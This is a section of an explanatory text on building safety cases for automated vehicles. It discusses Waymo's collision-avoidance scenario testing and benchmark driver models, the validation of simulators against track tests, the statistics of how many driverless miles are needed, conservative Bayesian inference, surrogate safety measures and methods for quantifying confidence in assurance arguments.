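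### Where the scenarios come from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes how Waymo builds its test scenarios, in which another road user always starts the conflict. Engineers first combine types of road user, starting positions, road layouts and manoeuvres, and discard combinations that cannot occur in the ODD or cannot lead to a conflict. They add complications such as low sun, steep hills and parked vehicles that block the view. They then compare the list with police crash records, recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, and logs from Waymo's cars.

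A new operational design domain (ODD) requires new scenarios. Waymo already had a driverless service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, when it was preparing to start in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Its test cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in Chandler. In San Francisco, they were 50 times as likely to encounter more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which a person breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

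Most of the scenarios began as sensor recordings from a test track. Engineers can change the positions and speeds in a recording to turn a manoeuvre that drivers performed safely into a near-collision in simulation. They generate sensor data artificially for scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with high speeds or trams.

### How much the scenarios cover

The set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios. About 48 per cent involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest involved another vehicle. Even a set this large cannot include every combination of speed, position and appearance, so engineers choose representative examples. For instance, they assume that when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes no difference whether the road has three lanes or five. The coverage argument depends on many such judgements about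 which details matter.

Waymo checked the coverage of its scenario set against 419 simulated collisions, which were derived from occasions when a test driver had taken over on the road. The set had no counterpart for 106 of them (25 per cent), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo concluded that the set already covered most conflicts, and it added scenarios for the missing ones. A reviewer might be more troubled that the set still lacked a quarter of the conflicts after over ten years of road testing.

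Adding the missing scenarios also doesn't show how many the larger set still lacks. Estimating that would take a fresh sample. If the larger set covered all of the next 419 independent conflicts, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that it lacked less than about 0.7 per cent of such conflicts.

Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, so the results cannot predict a crash rate, and the company does not use them for that. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes using data to decide which scenarios a developer should reasonably foresee. This would make the cut-off for foreseeable scenarios explicit, but there will be the least data on the rarest events.

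A fixed set of test scenarios lets Waymo compare successive software releases. Engineers can also run the set while changing the software, which creates a risk that the ADS becomes better at these 13,000 tests than at conflicts in general. A developer can check for this by withholding some scenarios until the final evaluation.

### Setting the pass mark

Waymo compares its ADS with NIEON, its model of a sober and attentive driver. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops:

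response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. Researchers estimated *a* and *b* from recordings of real drivers. Waymo makes the test harder or easier by changing *a*. At 25 mph, adding 0.2 seconds to *a* makes the benchmark driver travel another 2.2 metres before reacting, so the benchmark is easier to beat. Waymo uses a lower *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, but its paper does not give the values.

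NIEON has one advantage over any real driver. The simulation tests braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever has the best outcome, while a person would have to choose without knowing how each would end.

The scenarios must also be suitably difficult. If NIEON could avoid every collision in a group, or none of them, Waymo would learn little about the ADS from the comparison. Waymo therefore varies NIEON's response time and tests whether NIEON's failure rate changes significantly. If it doesn't, engineers add more scenarios to the group.

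Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians, or 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. These thresholds can distort the comparison. Ten vehicle collisions with a 4 per cent risk each would count as no serious-injury events, while a single vehicle collision with a 6 per cent risk would count as one.

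Waymo reports that its ADS met both criteria, but it published no scores for the groups, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly it passed. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so good results in the rest of a group could hide repeated failures in one kind of situation. The collision count leaves out crashes in which the ADS was stationary or was hit only from behind. The tests also do not estimate whether an emergency stop would cause a second crash with a vehicle outside the original conflict.

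Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that scenario tests generally focus on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of driving. The earlier example of a car that brakes well but follows too closely illustrates the problem.

### Results from fatal crashes

Waymo published more detailed results for a much smaller set of conflicts. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler and replaced one of the drivers with the ADS. In 16 cases, the ADS had to respond urgently to another road user.

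| | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The ADS prevented only two more collisions than NIEON, which is too few to establish a general advantage. NIEON also started each conflict at the same speed and position as the ADS. The study therefore compares only their emergency responses, and does not test whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

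Fatal crashes are also a selective sample, because they include only situations that went badly wrong for human drivers. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) points out that studies of human accidents provide no information about situations that people already handle safely. An ADS could therefore prevent most of the crashes that human drivers have and still cause new ones in situations that they handle safely.

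Waymo (2026) has since introduced a broader benchmark, ReD (Reference Driver), which simulates how a careful person updates their beliefs about what others will do and chooses between braking, swerving or both. Unlike NIEON, ReD can also slow down before a conflict begins, which addresses a criticism of the older model. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo and three for Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test the model. Its announcement gives no scores for its own ADS against ReD, and the 2026 edition of *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* still uses NIEON.

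### An independent test of two benchmark drivers

A UN regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways includes two other models of a "competent and careful" driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in front of a driver. They replaced the driver's braking in each recording with the model's, keeping the car at a constant speed until the model braked.

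The first model starts to perceive a cut-in once the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second model uses graded measures of danger instead of fixed limits, and braked much earlier than the real drivers.

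The first model's failure rate of 8 per cent looks poor, even allowing that a realistic model might crash in a few of the 38 cases, all of which the real drivers escaped. Olleja and colleagues drew those cases from 685 recorded events, of which only three were crashes. An ADS could beat the first model and still be worse than an ordinary attentive driver, while a reasonable ADS might fail against the second. The sample is small, covers only one kind of conflict and provides no direct evidence about NIEON or ReD, but it shows why a developer has to validate its benchmark driver as well as its ADS.

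### Testing the simulator on a closed course

An ADS may pass a test in simulation but fail it on the road, which gives false confidence, or fail in simulation but pass on the road, which is a false alarm. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the same tests in both settings and reporting all four pass/fail combinations. An invented set of 200 paired tests shows why.

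| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 8 |

The simulated and real results agreed in 94 per cent of the tests, but the simulator missed four of the 12 real failures.

For each new driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track, using the software it plans to release and soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most tests, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A simulated car that is further ahead has usually braked later, so the second condition should make the simulation pessimistic.

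This evidence is useful but has gaps. The first criterion compares totals, so the simulator could pass even if it predicted collisions in the wrong scenarios. The track tests use only soft dummies, so they do not directly check simulated collisions between vehicles, which feature in 52 per cent of the scenarios.

Waymo also ran the simulated tests about ten times with the same software. In 95 per cent of comparisons, the collision score for a group changed by no more than 1.5 per cent of its scenarios. The simulator's results are therefore consistent, though they could contain the same error in every run.

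Weather needs a separate check, and Waymo reran all the scenarios with simulated light fog because its ODD includes such conditions. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, examines whether engineers can measure the gap between simulated and real conditions, and whether that gap changes the conclusion of the test. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a better image can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the result of a test near the car's braking limit.

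Few researchers have traced how an error affects the test result. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 used measurements from more than one of four areas: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 did not necessarily show how an error in one area affected another.

Track tests also provide evidence about the vehicle itself, such as its stopping distance. But staff rehearse each test and mark lines that nobody may cross, so the track lacks much of the disorder of a real street.

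### Supervised driving and "what if" simulation

In a new place, Waymo starts with manual driving, then lets the ADS drive with a trained operator who can take over. By September 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles with the ADS in control, of which 74,000 were driverless. Supervised driving shows how the ADS behaves around road users whose actions are not staged, but it cannot establish a death rate by itself because that would take hundreds of millions of miles.

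The operator also makes the record look better by preventing crashes. To correct for this, engineers run a counterfactual simulation of what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. It starts from the recorded moment of the takeover, lets the ADS continue driving, and models how other road users would have responded.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists both the contacts that happened and those that the simulations predicted. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019, with 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. That is 3.0 actual contacts per million miles, or 7.7 with the simulated ones included. If the simulations were right, leaving out the simulated contacts would have underestimated the rate by more than half.

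The result can depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. Suppose an ADS is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, and starts to brake hard for a plastic bag. The operator overrides it and drives on. Another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, and both cars can brake equally hard. The simulation now has to work out what would have happened if the ADS had kept braking:

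- If the simulator replays the following car exactly as recorded, it never brakes and hits the ADS.
- If the simulated driver reacts in 0.8 seconds, the car travels 12 metres before braking and stops 3 metres short.
- If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, the car would need 22.5 metres and there is a collision.

A simulation can overstate the risk of a collision if it replays the recording, or understate it if it makes every simulated driver alert. Waymo uses both single simulated responses and ranges of possible responses. With a range, the analyst can record, for example, a 20 per cent chance of a collision instead of a yes or no. Waymo acknowledges that a fair amount of uncertainty remains, especially about pedestrians and cyclists.

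A driver model trained on real driving may still behave unrealistically. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a driver model on each of 3,279 real lane changes and then put it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of cases. Researchers had designed it to help automated cars predict other drivers, but the same problem could occur with models that simulate other drivers in tests.

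Developers can also run new software on old driving logs, which is much faster than driving the miles again. However, the recorded traffic was responding to the old software or to a human driver, so developers have to simulate more of the traffic's behaviour as the new software's driving departs from the recording.

### What a formal proof covers

Testing can miss an error whose effects appear only later. Krook and colleagues give the example of a car that decides to drive past a pedestrian at the roadside too fast to stop if the pedestrian steps out. Nothing happens unless the pedestrian does so, and the car may pass hundreds of tests. A formal proof covers every sequence of events that a mathematical model allows, including those in which the pedestrian steps out.

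Krook and colleagues start with limits on how often a car may hit a pedestrian. Impacts below 10 km/h may occur at most once in 100,000 hours of driving, and those above 40 km/h at most once in a billion hours. They assume that a pedestrian appears in the road once every 1,000 hours on urban roads where the car drives at 50 km/h. In each such encounter, the probability of an impact above 40 km/h can therefore be no more than:

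1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in a million

Engineers then write the safety requirement as a logical rule. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, □*φ* means that *φ* is always true. For example, *φ* could be "the car is not hitting a pedestrian". The engineers also model the sensors, planning software, brakes and surroundings, and a computer checks whether the rule follows from the models.

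The proof holds only under its assumptions. One is that the car always slows down at least as hard as the planning software requests. Others might be that the sensors detect every pedestrian within a certain distance and that nobody runs faster than a certain speed. If all the assumptions hold, there is no impact, so an impact can happen only if at least one of them fails:

P(impact) ≤ P(sensing assumption fails) + P(braking assumption fails) + P(surroundings assumption fails)

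The developer can divide the permitted one in a million among the three, for example as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in a million. The total remains a valid upper limit even if the failures tend to happen together, whereas the braking example above multiplied probabilities and so needed the failures to be independent.

In the safety case, the proof supports the claim that the whole car meets its requirement if each part meets its own, so reviewers no longer have to rely on their own judgement for this step. The developer still has to show that the real sensors miss fewer than 0.5 pedestrians per million encounters, which is probably the hardest part of the argument. The proof also covers only a simplified design, not the actual hardware and code.

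Machine-learned vision is especially difficult to include in a safety case because it has no complete specification. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, warn that the properties of vision software that matter most for safety may be impossible to prove. Researchers can prove pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the software's output. Bloomfield and colleagues say this does not show that the whole system is robust.

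### Evidence with a shared weakness

A safety case may cite several successful tests of the same claim. If those tests share a simulator, a dataset or an assumption, one mistake could affect them all, so they add less confidence than they appear to.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its ADS is unsafe, and it runs two simulated tests. A safe ADS always passes, and an unsafe one has a 10 per cent chance of passing each test by mistake. In the shared case below, 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a possible simulator flaw that would make an unsafe ADS pass both tests.

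| Evidence | Chance that an unsafe ADS passes | Remaining chance that the ADS is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 2.4% |
| Two independent tests | 1% | 0.25% |
| Two tests that share the simulator | 8.04% | 2.0% |

The last column is calculated using Bayes' rule. After one test, the value is (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 per cent. A second independent test cuts the remaining doubt by a factor of ten, but a second test with the same simulator hardly reduces it.

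This affects how much weight to give Waymo's results. The company used the same simulation platform and benchmark driver for the 13,000 scenarios and the 16 fatal conflicts. If the platform made the ADS react too quickly, both results would be too favourable. A reviewer should therefore not treat them as two independent successes, although the first relied mainly on recorded sensor data and the second on artificial data.

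A second simulator helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Lambertenghi and colleagues found no proof that agreement between simulators means agreement with reality, and they ask simulator makers to document what their products have in common. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise advise developers not to assume that failures are independent, and to measure their correlation where possible.

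Favarò and colleagues argue that combining several methods gives a fuller picture of the remaining risk. This is true even when the methods share a simulator, provided they examine different hazards. Overlapping tests become a problem when a developer uses them to claim greater certainty about the same hazard.

A developer can make the overlap visible by listing the simulator, datasets and main assumptions beside each item of evidence in the GSN diagram. In the earlier left-turn argument, this would show that Sn3 and Sn4 both depend on simulated drivers. If real drivers brake later than the simulated ones, the estimates for overlooked vehicles and misjudged gaps could both be too low.

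## Calculating what test miles add to the argument

Human drivers in the United States go about 83 million miles between deaths, so one million miles driven without killing anyone provides very little evidence about a fleet's death rate. A developer can calculate how many miles would be enough and how much the rest of the safety case can reduce that number.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose an ADS has a constant death rate of *λ* per mile, and a death in one mile does not change the chance of a death in another. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then:

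P(no deaths) = exp(−*λn*)

The developer wants to show that *λ* is below a limit *r*. If the true rate were *r* or higher, the chance of seeing no deaths would be at most exp(−*rn*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence:

*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 3.0 ÷ *r*

At 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 250 million miles. At 1.10, the 2025 rate in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), *n* is 272 million miles, because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

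*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) introduced this calculation to the debate about automated vehicles. It used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would have taken a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Waymo's fleet, the largest, has now driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). But Waymo drove those miles only after removing the driver, and the distance alone doesn't pass the test, which also requires that nobody died and that the death rate stayed constant.

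"95 per cent confidence" here means that an ADS at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, though many good systems would fail too. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the ADS is safe enough.

| True death rate of the ADS | Chance of driving 250 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as the human rate | 5% |
| 20% lower | 9% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
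| One tenth of the human rate | 74% |

A developer can plan a longer test of 395 million miles that allows one death, but it has to choose this in advance. If it aims for 250 million miles without a death and extends the test to 395 million only after someone dies, an ADS with the same death rate as human drivers has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing at one of the two distances.

### Showing that an ADS is safer than people

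A developer that wants to show a modest improvement has to tell two similar death rates apart, and counts of deaths vary a lot by chance. If a fleet would cause 100 deaths on average, the actual number will often be ten higher or lower. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as:

*n* = *λ*ₐ × ((1.645 + *z*) ÷ (*λ*ₕ − *λ*ₐ))²

Here *λ*ₕ is the human rate and *λ*ₐ the rate the developer expects of its ADS. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false pass to 5 per cent, and *z* sets the chance that a better ADS passes. An ADS that is 20 per cent safer than the 2013 human rate needs 5 billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of passing (*z* = 0) and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance (*z* = 0.842). At a human rate of 1.20, an 80 per cent chance takes about 10 billion miles, over which the ADS would kill about 99 people and human drivers 124. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates,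 smaller improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. For an ADS that is 5 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles.

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Show that the ADS is no worse, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
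| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it changes over time and misses unreported crashes. They conclude that developers cannot establish a vehicle's safety before release by test driving alone.

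### Adding confidence from the argument

By the time a developer removes the driver, it already has some evidence that its ADS is safe from hazard analysis, simulation and track tests. Bayesian inference can include this evidence in a prior, which gives a probability to each possible death rate, and then update those probabilities as the test miles accumulate.

Engineers rarely have a complete prior. They might be able to defend the statement "we are 90 per cent confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate", but not a probability for every rate above and below that. Analysts often fill the gap with a standard formula, and when there are no deaths in the data, the choice of formula strongly affects how many miles are needed. With a uniform prior, the developer needs 250 million death-free miles to be 95 per cent sure of meeting the limit of 1.20. With the Jeffreys prior,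 another common choice, it needs 160 million, although neither prior is based on knowledge of the vehicle.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a way round this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Let *t* be the confidence that the death rate is at most *e*, where *e* is lower than the limit *r*. The worst prior that fits this belief has two parts:

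- It puts all of *t* exactly at *e*. Of all the rates up to *e*, this is the one least likely to produce a death-free record, so the record supports it least.
- It puts the remaining 1 − *t* just above *r*. Of all the rates that break the limit, this is the one most likely to produce a death-free record by luck.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the ADS meets the limit after *n* miles without a death:

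P(rate ≤ *r*) = *t* × exp(−*en*) ÷ [*t* × exp(−*en*) + (1 − *t*) × exp(−*rn*)]

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*] ÷ (*r* − *e*)

If *r* is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, *e* is a tenth of that, and *t* is 0.9, the logarithm is ln(2.11) = 0.747. Dividing it by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles.

| Prior confidence *t* that the rate is at most a tenth of the limit | Death-free miles for 95% confidence of meeting the limit |
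|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. A probability of 95 per cent is odds of 19 to 1, and every 64 million death-free miles doubles the odds. A developer with *t* = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1 and needs slightly more than one doubling to reach 19 to 1, while a developer with *t* = 0.5 starts at even odds and needs more than four.

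Zhao and colleagues also report 69 million miles for *t* = 0.9, although they set *r* at 1.09 and *e* at a hundredth of *r*. The two results agree because *r* − *e* happens to be almost the same in both.

The required mileage also depends on *e*. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident only that the ADS is 20 per cent better than the limit. They would then need 311 million miles, which is more than the test with no prior requires. An ADS with that death rate would be expected to kill about three people over those miles, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the ADS is as good as they think. The method never supports a claim that the rate is lower than *e*, however far the fleet drives without a death.

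Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior depends on the question. The prior above gives the lowest probability of meeting the limit, but not the highest expected number of deaths, because a bad ADS could have a death rate far above *r*. After 10 million death-free miles with *t* = 0.9, this prior gives an expected rate of 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles. If the doubtful 10 per cent instead stands for an ADS that kills someone about every 10 million miles, the expected rate becomes 0.51, because such an ADS would still have had roughly a one in three chance of a clean record. An assessor who reused the first prior would therefore underestimate the expected deaths by more than half.

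### Earning the prior confidence

Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the test miles needed by 203 million. The whole reduction comes from the argument, because each mile is only as informative as before, so the argument has to be as convincing as 203 million miles of driving without a death. If the developer claims 0.9 when its evidence justifies only 0.7, it will stop after 69 million miles, believing it has reached 95 per cent when the correct figure is 83 per cent.

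Early in a deployment, the result depends almost entirely on *t*. With *t* = 0.9, one million death-free miles raise the probability from 90 to 90.1 per cent, and 20 million raise it to 91.8. To be 95 per cent confident after 20 million miles, the developer would need to start with a *t* of almost 0.94.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *t* on the fraction of earlier systems with similar safety arguments that turned out to be as safe as claimed. Nuclear engineers may have enough comparable systems for this, but driverless cars have almost no such record. Failure-free simulation can also raise *t* if the simulator is realistic. If the developer uses ten million test miles to justify *t*, it cannot count them again in *n*.

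A simple safety subsystem that stops the car when the main software makes a mistake might provide a stronger basis for a safety case, because engineers could check it far more thoroughly than a large machine-learned model. But Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that such a monitor also has to perceive the road. With crude perception, it will either miss hazards or brake for harmless objects such as snowflakes, and making its perception sophisticated enough to avoid these errors would leave engineers unable to verify it.

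Jackson and colleagues propose that the main software select the sensor readings that show the path is clear and pass them to the monitor as a certificate. The sensors sign the readings, so the main software cannot invent them, and the monitor only has to check that the readings cover the path densely enough. The team built and formally verified this design for obstacle detection with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This could justify more confidence in that one function, though the developer would still need an argument about the sensors and brakes. It would fall far short of showing, with 90 per cent confidence, that a whole robotaxi service is ten times as safe as human drivers.

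### New software and new places

The calculations so far assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. But developers change their software all the time, and Jackson and colleagues argue that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles.

That is the strictest view. Zhao and colleagues let developers carry over some of the evidence if they can state a confidence *φ* that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and *t* is 0.9.

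| Confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from the start because the engineers know less about the new version. They had 90 per cent confidence that the old version was far safer than the limit, but they know only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If they can make a separate argument for the new version, they should add it to the calculation.

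If a developer is 99 per cent confident that each update has not made the automated driving system worse, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 82 per cent confident that none of 20 updates has. It therefore needs new evidence about the current version, such as repeated scenario tests, and cannot simply add up the fleet's lifetime mileage.

Moving to a new area raises the same problem, and the same method applies. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of one company's expansion in San Francisco. During early testing, its cars drove in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate for that mix of driving was over 30 per cent above the average. If the risk in a test area is 30 per cent lower than in the service area, 250 million test miles count as about 175 million, and the upper limit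 on the death rate rises from 1.2 to 1.7 per 100 million miles.

An average over all miles is also weak evidence about rare conditions. If one per cent of the 250 million miles were in heavy rain, the developer has 2.5 million death-free miles in heavy rain. Alone, those miles show only that the death rate in heavy rain is below 120 per 100 million miles, a limit 100 times the human average.

Deaths may also come in clusters, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. Suppose an ADS causes deaths at the same rate as human drivers, but a shared fault makes them always occur in threes. There would then be a third as many fatal events, and the chance of driving 250 million miles without one would be 37 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes each mile is independent of the others, and they leave correlated failures to future work.

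### After a fatal crash

A single death changes the worst prior. A nearly perfect ADS would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against that possibility. To be conservative, the assessor now has to put *t* at the lowest possible death rate, *f*, instead of at *e*. The distance for 95 per cent confidence becomes:

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − *t*) × *r* ÷ (*t* × *f*)] ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Zhao and colleagues set *f* at one death per 10¹⁵ miles because tyres and engines can fail even if the driving software is perfect. With that value and the earlier inputs, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to 1.4 billion. In an example with 43 deaths, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work, found that the conservative method still needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

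This result depends heavily on *f*, and a value of 10⁻¹⁵ is hard to justify. However well an ADS drives, other drivers will sometimes crash into it and kill someone, so the lowest achievable rate is probably much higher. If *f* is one death per 10 billion miles, the required mileage falls from 1.4 billion to 465 million. An assessor using this method after a death should therefore show the result for several values of *f*.

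The formula also treats the death as bad luck. An investigation might find a specific fault, such as software that loses track of a pedestrian after a collision. The developer would then have to fix the fault, which creates a new version, and explain why its argument had not covered the fault. If reviewers responded by lowering *t* from 0.9 to 0.5, the new version would need 273 million death-free miles. But if the ADS was stationary at a red light when a speeding car hit it, reviewers might learn very little about the software from the death.

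### Predicting deaths from minor events

Because deaths are so rare, developers also count events that happen more often, such as minor crashes, near-collisions and takeovers by test drivers. These are called surrogate events when analysts use them to predict rarer, more serious ones. The prediction has two factors:

deaths per mile = surrogate events per mile × deaths per surrogate event

A fleet can measure the first factor within a few million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers show one death for every 174 reported crashes. If an ADS had half as many crashes and this ratio held, there would be half as many deaths.

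The second factor is the weak point, because it comes from human crashes and may not apply to an ADS. The table below splits the human crash rate into two invented groups.

| | Deaths per 1,000 crashes | Human crashes per 100 million miles | ADS crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed crashes | 0.5 | 180 | 18 |
| High-speed crashes | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| All crashes | | 190 | 33 |
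| **Deaths per 100 million miles** | | **1.09** | **1.51** |

The ADS has 83 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers but kills 38 per cent more people. An analyst who applied the human ratio of deaths to crashes to the ADS's 33 crashes would predict 0.19 deaths per 100 million miles, an eighth of the true figure. The ADS is very good at avoiding scrapes in slow traffic, but these have different causes from high-speed crashes.

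Analysts can reduce this problem by treating each type of conflict separately and estimating the chance of death from the speed and angle of each impact. They still have to assume that the ADS has no rare failure with a cause of its own. Only severe crashes could fully confirm the ratio for an ADS, and analysts use the surrogate to avoid waiting for those crashes.

Waymo uses surrogates in this limited way. It predicts collision rates by severity, using real collisions, near-collisions and simulated collisions. A separate criterion covers scenarios with a high potential for injury, and one of its measures is how often engineers still discover new scenarios of this kind. A low rate of minor crashes is less reassuring if they keep finding them.

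Takeovers by test drivers, known as disengagements, are a particularly poor surrogate. Zhao and colleagues point out that a nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, while an inattentive one may miss a real hazard without crashing. Drivers may also become less alert as the software improves, so the rate can fall partly because they intervene less often than they should. A company judged on this number also has a reason to discourage takeovers instead of making the car safer.

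The trend over time can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but advise against using them to judge safety, because a model fitted to past improvements will not show that the latest update has made the car worse until the failures begin.

Surrogates are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Suppose there is normally one death for every 100 serious near-collisions. An ADS at the human death rate would then have 1.2 such near-collisions per million miles, or six in five million miles. If a fleet has 15 in that distance, the developer should investigate before anyone dies, because the chance of seeing at least that many at the human rate is only about 0.1 per cent. If the fleet has only two, the developer still has to show that the ratio of near-collisions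 to deaths holds for its vehicle before claiming a lower death rate.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

Conservative Bayesian inference needs a value for *t*, a measure of confidence in an argument. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate such a measure. Typically, experts rate their confidence in each item of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings at each level of the argument diagram, up to the top claim. Some methods use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates doubt due to contrary evidence from doubt due to a lack of evidence.

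Confidence in the top goal can depend heavily on the formula used to calculate it. The left-turn argument's top goal needed all four of its sub-goals to be true, and nobody had yet developed the sub-goal about crashes with pedestrians and others. If reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each of the other three and 10 per cent confident in that one, a simple average gives 74 per cent confidence in the top goal. Multiplying gives 8.6 per cent if the doubts are independent. The top goal cannot be more probable than any sub-goal it needs, so any answer above 10 per cent must be wrong.

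Multiplying the probabilities of sub-claims is unreliable in large arguments. Suppose the top claim depends on 100 sub-claims, each with a probability of 99 per cent. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is 37 per cent. If every doubt has the same cause, it is 99 per cent, and if no two can occur together, it is zero. Aurora's safety case has almost 500 claims, and nobody knows how all the doubts about them are related. A developer could also raise the calculated probability by merging claims, without making the truck any safer.

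Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer and rarely tested their method in a controlled experiment or on past systems. Graydon and Holloway also showed that the methods could give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

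Their objection applies to *t* too, because there is so little driverless-car history to base it on. Zhao and colleagues' method protects the assessor from unjustified assumptions about the rest of the prior, but not from an inflated *t*.

The formula is more defensible when used in reverse. The developer reports its death-free miles and calculates the *t* it would need. After 100 million miles, for example, it would need to have started with 87 per cent confidence that its death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate. Reviewers can then discuss whether the argument justifies that much confidence. They may still disagree, but they will know how much of the conclusion depends on their judgement.

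### Assurance 2.0

In their 2020 study of automated vehicles, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that safety cases needed more emphasis on reasoning and evidence to be robust. Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this idea into an approach called Assurance 2.0. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case and propose judging it in three ways.

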